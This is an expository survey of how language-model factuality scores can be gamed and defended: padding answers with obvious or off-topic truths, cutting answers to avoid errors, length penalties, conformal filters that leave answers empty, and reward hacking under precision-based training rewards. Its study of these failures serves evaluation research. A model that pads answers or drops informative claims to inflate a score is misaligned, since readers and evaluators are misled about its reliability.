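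A system can bring its per-claim error rate below any limit above zero by adding enough obvious truths. To reach an error rate of r, it needs m = f/r − T additions. The Curie biography would need 90 to reach 1% and 990 to reach 0.1%.

The pooled rate is easier to manipulate than the averaged rate, because a system can put all the padding into a few responses. Suppose a system writes a hundred biographies like this one and adds 4,000 obvious truths to just one of them. The pooled rate falls from 10% to 2% (100 false claims out of 5,000), but the averaged rate falls only to 9.9%. An evaluator would notice a biography with 4,000 extra claims, but a system could pad less conspicuously by doing it only in answers to prompts that invite long lists.

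FActScore's penalty for short responses increases the incentive to pad them. Adding five obvious truths to a response of five true claims removes the penalty and raises the score from 36.8% to 100%.

Padding can also consist of repetition, such as "Marie Curie was a physicist" followed by "Marie Curie worked in physics", or of true statements about something else, such as the length of the Seine. Both lower the per-claim error rate just as obvious truths do, but an evaluator can catch repetition by comparing the claims with one another, and off-topic statements by comparing them with the prompt. Neither check catches an obvious truth such as "Marie Curie had a name", because it is on topic and appears only once.

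### Training models to write worthless biographies

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues ran what was probably the first systematic test of padding by training models to produce it. They wrote two sample biographies for each of five people. One was uninformative, saying for example that the person exists, can breathe and has achieved something. The other repeated a single easy fact, and the sample for the footballer Adil Rami took twenty sentences to say that he plays football. They had Mistral 7B, a small open model, write many more texts of both kinds based on these samples, then used those texts to train copies of Mistral 7B and of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The trained models wrote in the same style even when given an ordinary request for a biography.

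Mistral 7B's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, its uninformative ones 83.0%, and its repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2 is a much weaker model with very little factual knowledge, but its uninformative biographies scored 82.2%, 28 points higher than Mistral 7B's ordinary ones. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%, probably because repetition raises the score only if the model can produce at least one true fact about the person to repeat.

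Padding raises the score less when ordinary answers already score high. When Jiang and colleagues used SAFE to score Mistral's answers to medical questions, its ordinary answers had a precision of 83.4% and its uninformative ones 83.6%.

The checker rejected about 17% of the claims even in the uninformative biographies. At that rate, ten independent claims would have an 84% chance of including at least one rejected claim. Padding of this quality would therefore do badly under a per-response measure, which no padding can improve.

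A second experiment tested whether padding can hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took clean biographies, extracted the supported claims, and had a language model make each one false with 50% probability. Another model merged the claims back into a readable text. The researchers then appended sentences from the models trained to pad. Adding fewer than ten of these sentences was enough to raise the FActScore of the corrupted biographies above that of the clean ones.

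The corrupted and clean biographies may have differed little in precision before padding. The corrupted ones seem to have contained only claims that were originally supported, about half of them now false, so their precision would have started at around 50%. If the clean biographies were like the ordinary ones in the first experiment, their precision averaged about 54%. Overtaking a biography with 90% precision would take far more padding. For example, a biography with 20 claims, half of them false, would need 80 added true claims to reach 90%.

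### Filtering out the padding

Jiang and colleagues' remedy is a filter called Core, which runs after a response is split into claims and before those claims are checked. It starts from a short list of statements that are true of nearly any subject of a given kind. For biographies, the list has nine entries, including that the person exists, breathes, is famous and has some abilities.

The filter then gives each claim a weight according to how surprising it is to someone who knows only the stock truths. A language model trained for this purpose estimates p(c | h), the probability that claim c is true given stock truth h, and the weight is:

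w(c) = the smallest value of −log p(c | h) across all stock truths h

Suppose the model gives "Marie Curie was once alive" a probability of 99% given that she breathes. With natural logarithms, that claim's weight is 0.01. If "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" has a probability of at most 0.1% given any stock truth, its weight is at least 6.9. The filter subtracts a small constant from every weight, so a claim that follows from a stock truth gets a weight slightly below zero.

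Next, a second model checks whether either claim in a pair implies the other. If "Marie Curie was a physicist" implies "Marie Curie was a scientist", the filter can keep only one of them. The filter then looks for the set of claims with the highest total weight that contains no such pair. This excludes claims with negative weights, since they would lower the total. A further condition limits how many of the chosen claims can be ones the splitter made up without support from the original text. The fact-checker checks only the remaining claims, and factual precision is the share of those that are supported.

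The weights also determine which version of a repeated claim the filter keeps. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins splits into four claims, from "Michael Collins was a pilot" up to the full statement that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. Each longer claim implies the shorter ones, so the filter can keep only one. If all claims had the same weight, it might keep the one about being a pilot, which is true even if the mission or the year is wrong. With surprise as the weight, it keeps the full statement.

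The filter also discourages a system from listing every possible answer. If a response says that a coin landed both heads and tails, a splitter may produce the combined claim and one claim for each side. Jiang and colleagues want such a response to score zero rather than 50%. If the combined claim is surprising enough to outweigh its two parts together, the filter keeps only that claim, which is false, so the response scores zero.

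The table shows the precision of Mistral 7B's texts, in percent, with and without the filter.

| Subject and measure | Filter | Ordinary | Uninformative | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | No | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| | Yes | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 |
| Biographies, SAFE | No | 61.7 | 84.8 | 80.6 |
| | Yes | 61.3 | 29.6 | 14.5 |
| Geography, FActScore | No | 79.9 | 86.7 | 84.9 |
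| | Yes | 78.3 | 53.7 | 32.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | No | 83.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| | Yes | 71.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

With the filter, both kinds of padded text score well below the ordinary text on every subject. The score for GPT-2's uninformative biographies falls from 82.2% to 0.7%. Padding the corrupted biographies no longer raises their score above that of the clean versions.

The filter usually lowers the score of ordinary text by a few points at most, but it lowers the score of the medical answers by twelve. Ordinary answers also contain some easy claims, which are more likely to be true than the rest. A certifier who adopted the filter would have to reset its limit, because 10% false claims is a stricter standard after filtering than before.

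### Limits of the filter

Jiang and colleagues warn that Core may not stop every kind of text designed to score well, and that it depends on the models that judge surprise and implication. It also depends on the list of stock truths. "Marie Curie lived in Europe" doesn't follow from any of the nine entries, so it would probably survive unless a more specific claim implied it. If it survives, it counts as much as the claim that she won a Nobel Prize, because the weights affect only which claims are kept, not how much each one adds to the score.

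Off-topic padding is a bigger problem for the basic filter. In an answer about Marie Curie, the filter would give a high weight to the length of the Seine, because that fact is very surprising to someone who knows only that Curie existed. Jiang and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by a relevance judgment of 0 or 1, which would give this claim a weight of 0.

The experiments also tested the filter only on crude padding. Jiang and colleagues trained their models to imitate the samples, not to get a high score from Core. A developer who trained a model to raise its filtered score might find padding that the filter misses, such as a long list of specific but very well-known facts.

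Later work weights claims by their importance to the question. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, whose first author, Miriam Wanner, had worked on Core, introduces 6,733 queries with responses minimally altered to omit or falsify key information. Existing measures were insensitive to these changes. The paper's own measures, called VITAL, detected them more reliably because they account for each claim's relevance and importance.

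This kind of weighting would also make padding less effective. If the ten claims in the Curie biography each had a weight of 1 and the forty obvious truths each had 0.01, the weighted error rate would be 1/10.4, or 9.6%, instead of 2%. Someone has to choose the weights, as with lists of important facts.

*Beyond Precision* weights only recall by importance, so padding can still raise precision, but it has little effect on the combined F1 score. In the earlier example with four listed facts, the Curie biography had a precision of 90% and a weighted recall of 67%, which gives an F1 of 0.77. Adding forty obvious truths would raise precision to 98% but F1 only to 0.79, because none of them is on the list and recall would stay at 67%.

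### Phrases without any facts

Some automatic scores rise even when the added text states no facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six measures of whether a summary is consistent with its source document. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and chose the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence saying that the summary agrees with the document.

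On four of the six measures, replacing a summary with one of these phrases raised the score by more than 0.2, even though the phrase summarized nothing. Appending a phrase to the summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting errors did. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace say they picked for effect, appending "The document discusses." raised the score of a false claim that water has a "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49.

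Adding random sentences from the source document can also raise a summary's score. When Ramprasad and Wallace added them to summaries that contained errors, scores on most of the measures often rose at least as much as when a person fixed the errors. This is close to ordinary padding, since the added sentences are true to the source but leave the errors in place.

The four vulnerable measures use specialized models to score a text's consistency, so the problem comes from what those models have learned to associate with accuracy rather than from a growing denominator. A tool that extracts claims first could discard "the document discusses" because the phrase contains no claim. The phrases barely changed the scores from GPT-4o-mini, a general language model prompted to judge the summary directly. Ramprasad and Wallace recommend that measures focus on a summary's core content, which is similar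 to filtering or weighting claims.

### Counting only relevant claims

An evaluator can also tell the model that extracts claims from an answer to ignore padding. OpenAI did this when it tested the GPT-5 models on public prompts. It told o3, which extracted the claims, to list only those relevant to answering the prompt and to list a repeated claim only once. A claim was relevant if its subject appeared in the prompt or was related to something in the prompt.

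The effect of off-topic padding depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the forty additions to the Curie biography are all true statements about the Seine. VeriScore has no relevance step, so it would count them and precision would rise to 98%. OpenAI's rule would exclude them and precision would stay at 90%. The original FActScore procedure keeps irrelevant claims in the denominator, so precision would fall to 18%. That deters padding, but the remaining 82% is not an error rate because it includes the forty true statements. OpenAI's rule is better for measuring falsehoods.

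The rule's "related to" test is loose, though, and a lenient grader might accept facts about Paris in an answer about someone who lived there. Obvious truths about Curie herself pass easily, since she is the subject of the prompt. The instruction about repeated claims should catch exact repetition, but the grader has to decide whether "worked in physics" repeats "was a physicist".

OpenAI's published figures give no sign that its models padded their answers with obvious truths. In the separate test on ChatGPT conversations, gpt-5-thinking made fewer claims per response than o3.

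### Adjusting scores for length

An evaluator can penalize length instead of judging each claim. OpenAI does this on HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against lists of criteria. HealthBench does not measure error rates, but it has a similar problem, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that long answers can raise scores without being more useful or safe in practice.

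To find out how much length is worth, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated a straight-line relationship between length and score. It then subtracts the estimated effect:

adjusted score = unadjusted score − b × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

The penalty b is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians), 2.99 for the main HealthBench test, and 3.92 for its hard version. A 2,000-character response keeps its score, and a shorter one gets a bonus.

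The adjustment can change which model comes first. In September 2026, OpenAI reported these results for the main test:

| Model | Average length | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 characters | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 characters | 56.9 | 58.3 |

Terra led by 1.8 points before the adjustment and trailed by 1.3 points after it.

The effect is much larger for a model from another developer. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives length-adjusted scores on the hard version of 25.25 for the medical model KMed-31B, whose answers average roughly 4,100 characters, and 41.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers average roughly 1,700. Undoing the adjustment gives about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for Sol. The length adjustment turns KMed-31B's lead of about 3 points into a deficit of about 16.

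A gap that large raises the question of whether the penalty is fair. OpenAI estimated it from its own models, and extra text from a different model could be worth more or less per character. The formula also penalizes a sentence about a dangerous drug interaction as much as an equally long sentence of filler.

Developers respond to the length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system of several AI agents, whose developers told it to cut filler but never doses, warning signs or possible diagnoses. Its average answer on HealthBench Professional shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which by itself reduced the penalty by 4.7 points. But the developers found that answers under 2,000 characters had the worst average score, 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000. The shortest answers left out essential details, and the bonus for brevity didn't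 make up for the points this lost.

A certifier couldn't apply OpenAI's length penalty to a factuality score unchanged. Adding forty sentences like "Marie Curie had a name" to the Curie biography raises its precision by 8 points. Those sentences take up about 1,000 characters, so the penalty would be 2.9 points at the HealthBench Professional rate or 6.0 at the rate for the main test, and padding would still raise the score. OpenAI's method measures how much a score rises when a model's answers are longer than usual, and deliberate padding can raise it faster.

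### What padding does to readers

In the padded Curie biography, one in ten of the informative claims is still false, but a reader who sees the system's 2% error rate will probably apply that figure to the claims they care about. The padding also makes the false claim harder to find. A reader who checks five claims at random has a 50% chance of finding it if there are ten claims, but only a 10% chance if there are fifty. Sensible readers wouldn't check the obvious claims, but they would still have to read them.

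Longer answers can also make people more confident without good reason. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question and a language model's answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In the experiment on length, 179 people in the United States each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. The explanations came in three lengths: long, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model; short, with a median of 24 to 34; and a minimal version of about nine words, which gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. Explanations of each length were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and every participant saw a mixture of all nine combinations.

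People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. Steyvers and colleagues tested these differences with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference. The Bayes factor was 25 for long versus short explanations and over 100 for short versus none, and they treat anything above 10 as strong evidence.

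The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, where chance would give 50%. The Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favours no real difference between the two conditions. The models' internal probabilities, which the participants didn't see, ranked the correct answer higher about 75% to 78% of the time.

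Participants could rarely make up for this with their own knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, which they also answered themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

The models in this experiment are old, and their long explanations were attempts to justify an answer, not padding. Readers would probably trust a biography less if it mentioned that Marie Curie could breathe. Padding that reads like ordinary background, such as a paragraph on what physicists do, seems more likely to have the effect that Steyvers and colleagues found, and is harder for a filter to catch.

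## Terse answers that avoid error by saying less

A system can leave out the claims most likely to be wrong instead of diluting its errors with obvious truths. If it cuts the Marie Curie biography to the one-line answer from earlier, "Marie Curie was a physicist", both error rates fall to zero, but F1 at 20 falls from 0.60 to about 0.10.

A system can do this without knowing which of its claims are false, as long as it knows which are the least certain. Suppose it has a 1% chance of being wrong about each of five claims, a 5% chance for each of three others, and a 20% chance for each of the last two, all independently. The table shows what happens on average as it drops the least certain claims:

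| Claims kept | Per-claim error rate | Chance of any error | F1 at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6% | 48% | 0.63 |
| Surest eight | 2.5% | 18% | 0.56 |
| Surest five | 1% | 5% | 0.40 |
| Surest one | 1% | 1% | 0.09 |

Deleting claims cannot raise the per-response error rate, even if the system picks them at random, because it can't add an error to a response that had none. The per-claim rate falls only if the deleted claims are less reliable than the rest. That is why the per-claim rate stays at 1% in the last step of the table while the per-response rate keeps falling.

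With each step, the user loses more true claims for every false one avoided. Going from ten claims to eight removes 1.6 true claims and 0.4 false ones on average, a ratio of four to one. Going from five claims to one removes 99 true claims for every false one.

Readers also find it harder to notice an omission than an error. They can look up a wrong date, but a short answer doesn't show what the system left out. An answer can also mislead when every claim in it is true. For example, an answer about a painkiller might say that it relieves headaches but omit a less certain warning about taking it during pregnancy.

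FActScore's penalty for short responses would bring a one-claim answer's score close to zero, but a system can cut a biography from forty claims to ten without triggering the penalty. Checking the biography against a list of required facts would show which of them are missing.

### What longer answers add

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's short answers are more reliable than its long ones. They asked it for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus and the Boston Tea Party, and varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. Their automatic checker compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and searches Google only if that page doesn't support the claim. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89% of 786 claims, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore.

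The share of supported claims in the biographies fell from 94.5% to 92.2% at 200 words, and to 90.5% in longer ones. It fell less on the other subjects, from 98.1% to 96.9%. The checker disagreed with people on 11% of claims, which is higher than any of the error rates these figures imply, so the downward trend is more trustworthy than the exact levels.

The number of errors per response rises much faster than the per-claim rate. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many claims GPT-4o made at each length, but the number is probably roughly proportional to the number of words. At 20 claims per 100 words, the biographies would contain:

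| Length | Claims | Per-claim error rate | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 20 | 5.5% | 1.1 | 18.9 |
| 200 words | 40 | 7.8% | 3.1 | 36.9 |
| 500 words | 100 | 9.5% | 9.5 | 90.5 |

When an answer grows from 100 to 500 words, the per-claim error rate rises by a factor of 1.7 and the number of errors by a factor of 8.6. Both factors hold for any fixed number of claims per 100 words. A limit on errors per response therefore rewards short answers far more than a limit on the per-claim rate does.

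Someone who asks for 100 words instead of 500 avoids 8.4 errors but gives up 71.6 true claims, or about 8.5 for each error avoided. On the other subjects, they give up about 28 true claims for each error avoided. Whether the shorter answer is better depends on how easily the reader can check the answer and how much harm an error would do.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. One was that early errors cause later ones, but when they altered the first sentence, they found almost no such effect. Another was that GPT-4o becomes less accurate as the text before it gets longer. They had it write about a person's early life or personal life at various lengths, followed by 200 words about the person's career, and checked only the career section. Precision there hardly changed with longer passages on early life (92.5% after about 100 words and 92.3% after about 400), and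 it rose slightly with longer passages on personal life.

The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of reliable facts. If so, 400 words on one topic should contain more errors than 200 words on each of two topics. Zhao and colleagues compared the two formats on the same people and topics. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when the model split the words between two topics. For early life and career, for example, it was 88.3% with the split and 86.0% without it.

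This is good evidence that the surest facts come first, although all of it comes from one model. One of the paper's examples fits less well. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he was chief justice of a state's high court from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrote that he became chief justice in 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as unsupported. It gave February 2010 again in the 500-word version, so it hadn't run out of facts about the date.

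A model that searches for information may not run out of accurate claims as soon as one that doesn't. In the finance test described earlier, the share of unconfirmed claims was almost the same in the shortest quarter of Kimi K3's responses as in the longest quarter.

### Deleting claims until a guarantee holds

Developers can also make omission an explicit procedure. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete the least certain claims from an answer until the rest is entirely true with a chosen probability, such as 80%. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a safety margin for new cases by looking at errors in earlier ones. It works as follows:

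1. A language model answers a set of n calibration questions. It splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
2. People label each claim as true or false.
3. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cutoff that would remove every false claim.
4. The developer sorts the n cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of answers with an error.
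5. When a new question comes in, the system deletes every claim that scores below this cutoff and joins the rest into a text.

With nine calibration answers and α = 20%, the developer takes the eighth-lowest cutoff. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the cutoff its answer needs is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth when added to the other nine. The chosen cutoff is high enough in eight of those ten cases, so the answer has an 80% chance of containing no false claims.

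The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of calibration questions. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions into halves for calibration and testing, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

In tests of the method on GPT-4, one confidence score that worked well came from having the model answer the same question five more times and counting how often each claim reappeared. In biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the answers lost around half their claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the share rose by about 15 percentage points and the answers lost a quarter of their claims. On mathematics problems, the same gain required removing only about a tenth of the claims.

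The shortened biographies can still be useful. The filter removed a birth date, a birthplace and three supposed award nominations from the journalist Michael Valpy's biography, but kept his work at *The Globe and Mail*, his books and his teaching.

Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a looser guarantee that allowed a set share of the remaining claims to be false, but they found little benefit.

### When the filter deletes everything

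An answer with no claims contains no false claims, so it counts as correct under the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto warned that the cutoff could be so high that answers became uninformative or even empty, and later tests at strict targets produced many empty answers.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied a similar filter to GPT-6 Luna and the older Llama 3.1 8B. The models could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering, and each judged whether the evidence supported its own claims, so the judgments may be lenient. For each of three question sets, Rehman and Yeh repeatedly split 60 questions into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. With a target of 95%, the results were:

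| Model and question set | Answers with any claim left | Of those, fully supported | Fully supported, counting empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 93% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 91% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 95% | 97% |

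The last column follows from a formula that Rehman and Yeh give:

fully supported overall = share empty + share not empty × share of those fully supported

For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, that is 82.8% + 17.2% × 89.1% ≈ 98%. The last column is almost the same in every row, although the share of questions answered ranges from 17% to 60%. A certifier who saw only that column would think the filter worked equally well in every case.

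Without the filter, GPT-6 Luna gave fully supported answers to about 65 of every 100 questions in Natural Questions, and its answers to the other 35 contained an unsupported claim. With the filter, about 15 answers were fully supported, 2 contained an unsupported claim, and 83 were empty. The filter therefore reduced the number of flawed answers by about 33 and the number of fully supported answers by about 50.

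The same formula shows a worse problem in an earlier test of GPT-4o-mini. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, at the 95% target, 97.2% of the model's HotpotQA answers and 96.4% of its Natural Questions answers were fully supported, but only 10.8% and 9.7% had any claims left. Subtracting the empty answers, which count as fully supported, leaves 8.0% and 6.1%. About 26% of the non-empty HotpotQA answers and 37% of the non-empty Natural Questions answers therefore contained an unsupported claim, far more than the 5% that the target suggests.

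The strict target is part of the reason so many answers are empty. With 30 calibration answers, 31 × 0.95 rounds up to 30, so the developer has to use the highest of the 30 cutoffs. A single false claim with a very high score can then raise the cutoff enough to leave most new answers empty. More calibration questions would make the cutoff vary less, but would not lower it much on average.

Better confidence scores would probably help more. Rehman and Yeh score a claim by how similar it is to a retrieved passage and how well that passage matched the search query. "Marie Curie died in 1944" is very similar to a passage with the correct year, 1934, so it could get a high score. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that small models that judge whether a text implies a claim worked consistently better than confidence scores from language models. It also found that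 the filters were unreliable when new questions differed from the calibration questions or the source material contained distracting text.

The same study warns that a filter can leave generic statements that are true but unhelpful. It proposes reporting how many answers are not empty, how many of those are factual, and whether what remains is enough to answer the question.

### Failing answers that don't address the request

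Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding test uses a simpler safeguard. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,719 prompts, each with a document and a request for a long answer based only on that document. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so the score is per-response and a vague answer has a good chance of passing. For example, a model asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

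To keep terse answers from scoring well by saying less, language models first judge whether the response adequately addresses the request. If it doesn't, it fails, however accurate it is. This check lowered the nine models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. The gaps between the two models before and after the check are both well within the margin of error.

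The small effect doesn't show that evasive answers were rare. A response failed the gate only if all three judges rejected it, because Jacovi and colleagues wanted to remove only the worst ones. GPT-4o, one of the judges, apparently caught only about 19% of the inadequate responses in a labelled test set, so a rule that also requires the other two to agree can't have caught more.

A gate also gives no reward for going beyond the minimum. If "Marie Curie was a physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" is enough to pass as a short biography, adding her discoveries can't improve the score but can introduce errors. F1 at K has the opposite problem of rewarding additions even when they are rather unlikely to be true.

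A more demanding gate lists the facts an answer has to include. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, do this for questions about images. People list the essential facts for each question, and a response counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge. The requirement has a large effect on the results:

| Model | No contradictions | Covers essential facts | Both |
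|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 58.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

GPT-5 mini had the fewest responses with contradictions of all 15 models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most responses that both avoided contradictions and included the essential facts. About 36% of GPT-5 mini's contradiction-free responses left out essential facts, compared with 20% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The automatic judge was far from perfect at assessing coverage, so small differences between models may not mean much.

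### When brevity causes errors

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, found that telling a model to be brief can make it repeat falsehoods, unlike the earlier cases where saying less made answers safer. The researchers took questions from satirical articles and posed them seriously to 17 models in English, French and Spanish. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins the elections. A model failed if it presented the satire as fact, as one did when it described a secret agreement between France and Italy.

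Each model answered about 430 of these prompts under neutral conditions and about 446 with an instruction to be brief, such as "in a few words". The brevity instruction made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with a drop of up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant difference.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave too little room for the nuance or justification needed to reject false content. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and it can't be the whole explanation. The three-word answer "That never happened" would have passed, as would "I know of no such plan." Perhaps the models treated a request for a few words as a request for a name. None of the 17 models had a separate reasoning stage. Newer models can question a premise before they write a short answer, so they may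 be less affected.

Brevity has different effects on different kinds of prompts. An open request, such as one for a biography, can be answered with many different claims, so a shorter answer can include only the safest ones. A question with a false premise calls for a specific claim, and no true one fits. If someone asks why Marie Curie turned down her second Nobel Prize, any reason is false, however short, and a good answer has to say that she accepted the prize.

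How a system shortens its answer also matters. An instruction to be brief can push the model towards a quick false answer. A conformal filter doesn't, because it removes low-scoring claims only after the model has finished its answer and had room to reject a false premise. The filter could still delete that correction if its score is too low.

Whether a brevity instruction reduces errors overall depends on how common false premises are. Suppose it lowers the per-response error rate by a percentage points on ordinary prompts and raises it by b points on prompts with a false premise. If s is the share of prompts with a false premise, the instruction increases the overall rate when:

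s > a / (a + b)

If brevity prevents errors in 10% of ordinary responses and causes them in 20% of responses to false premises, it causes more errors than it prevents once false premises make up more than a third of prompts. For a system that already makes few errors on ordinary prompts, brevity might prevent errors in only 1% of those responses, and the threshold would fall to about 5%. Evaluators would miss the errors brevity causes if their test contained no false premises.

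## What happens when models are trained on these measures

Jiang and colleagues deliberately produced padding by training models on worthless texts. Padding and terse answers can also appear unintentionally when developers train a model on a factuality score.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program gives each answer a score, called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average and less likely to write answers like those that scored below it. This repeats over thousands of prompts.

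Suppose the reward is factual precision, and a model writes four biographies of Marie Curie. Three are detailed, with precisions of 90%, 85% and 85%. The fourth says only that she was a physicist, so its precision is 100%. The average is 90%, so training makes one-line biographies more likely and two of the three detailed ones less likely. This requires neither an understanding of the score nor an intent to cheat. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward hacking" for a model increasing its reward while moving away from the quality the reward should represent.

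### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Xilun Chen and colleagues, who developed FactGRPO, tried to prevent both kinds of gaming with a reward that has three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

Here F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims, both counted by a faster version of VeriScore. The first term is close to factual precision. The second, weighted by λ, rewards detail, and the third, weighted by μ, is meant to keep answers relevant. During training, the judge was the original model, which compared each new answer with its own.

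They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 4,000 synthetic questions. The six test sets were LongFact, biographies, two collections of fact-seeking requests (FAVA and AlpacaFact), and two sets of especially difficult prompts (FactBench-Hard and Factory-Hard). GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, and the win rate is how often it preferred the trained model's. The table gives averages over the six sets:

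| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small detail weight (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
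| All three, large detail weight (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail had the highest precision and the lowest win rate. Xilun Chen and colleagues found that it had improved its claim counts by adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. It made 63% more supported claims than the original model and less than half as many unsupported ones, so someone who saw only those counts would probably choose it.

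They saw an extreme case in an early experiment, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law instead. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%. The three models trained with it had almost the same precision, but the one with the large detail weight made 17.0 unsupported claims per response, compared with 10.8 for the one without a detail term. A per-claim error rate would barely show this 57% increase.

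The formula explains why the extra errors appeared. If an answer has 30 supported claims out of 40, then without the detail term, adding another claim raises the expected reward only if that claim has more than a 73% chance of being supported. With λ = 0.1, a 65% chance is enough, because a supported claim also earns credit for detail. A larger λ lowers this threshold further, so adding less certain claims can still raise the expected reward.

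The model trained on precision alone didn't become terse, perhaps because of the 1 in the denominator of the precision term. Xilun Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but Amatya and colleagues point out that it favours longer answers at the same precision. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 1/2, while an answer with thirty scores 30/31.

The relevance term is also limited, because losing the comparison with the reference answer lowers the reward by at most 0.1. Adding forty obvious truths to the Curie biography, which has nine true claims out of ten, raises the precision term from 9/11 to 49/51, a gain of 0.14, so padding on that scale would raise the reward even if the judge noticed it. When Amatya and colleagues trained their own version, they found that the reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims, and that 36% of the model's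 biographies contained some. That share was at the bottom of the range for the models that wrote at length (36% to 46%), so it doesn't show that the training caused the padding. Their run also had only a tenth of the original number of training steps. It raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on fact-seeking instructions, while the number of supported claims fell slightly on both.

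### Shorter answers from offline training

Xilun Chen and colleagues also tried offline training, where the model learns from a fixed collection of answers. They had the model write ten answers to each question, kept the one with the highest precision, and trained the model to imitate it. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

Choosing the answer with the highest share of correct claims tends to favour short answers, even if their claims are no more reliable, because an answer with few claims is more likely to have no errors.

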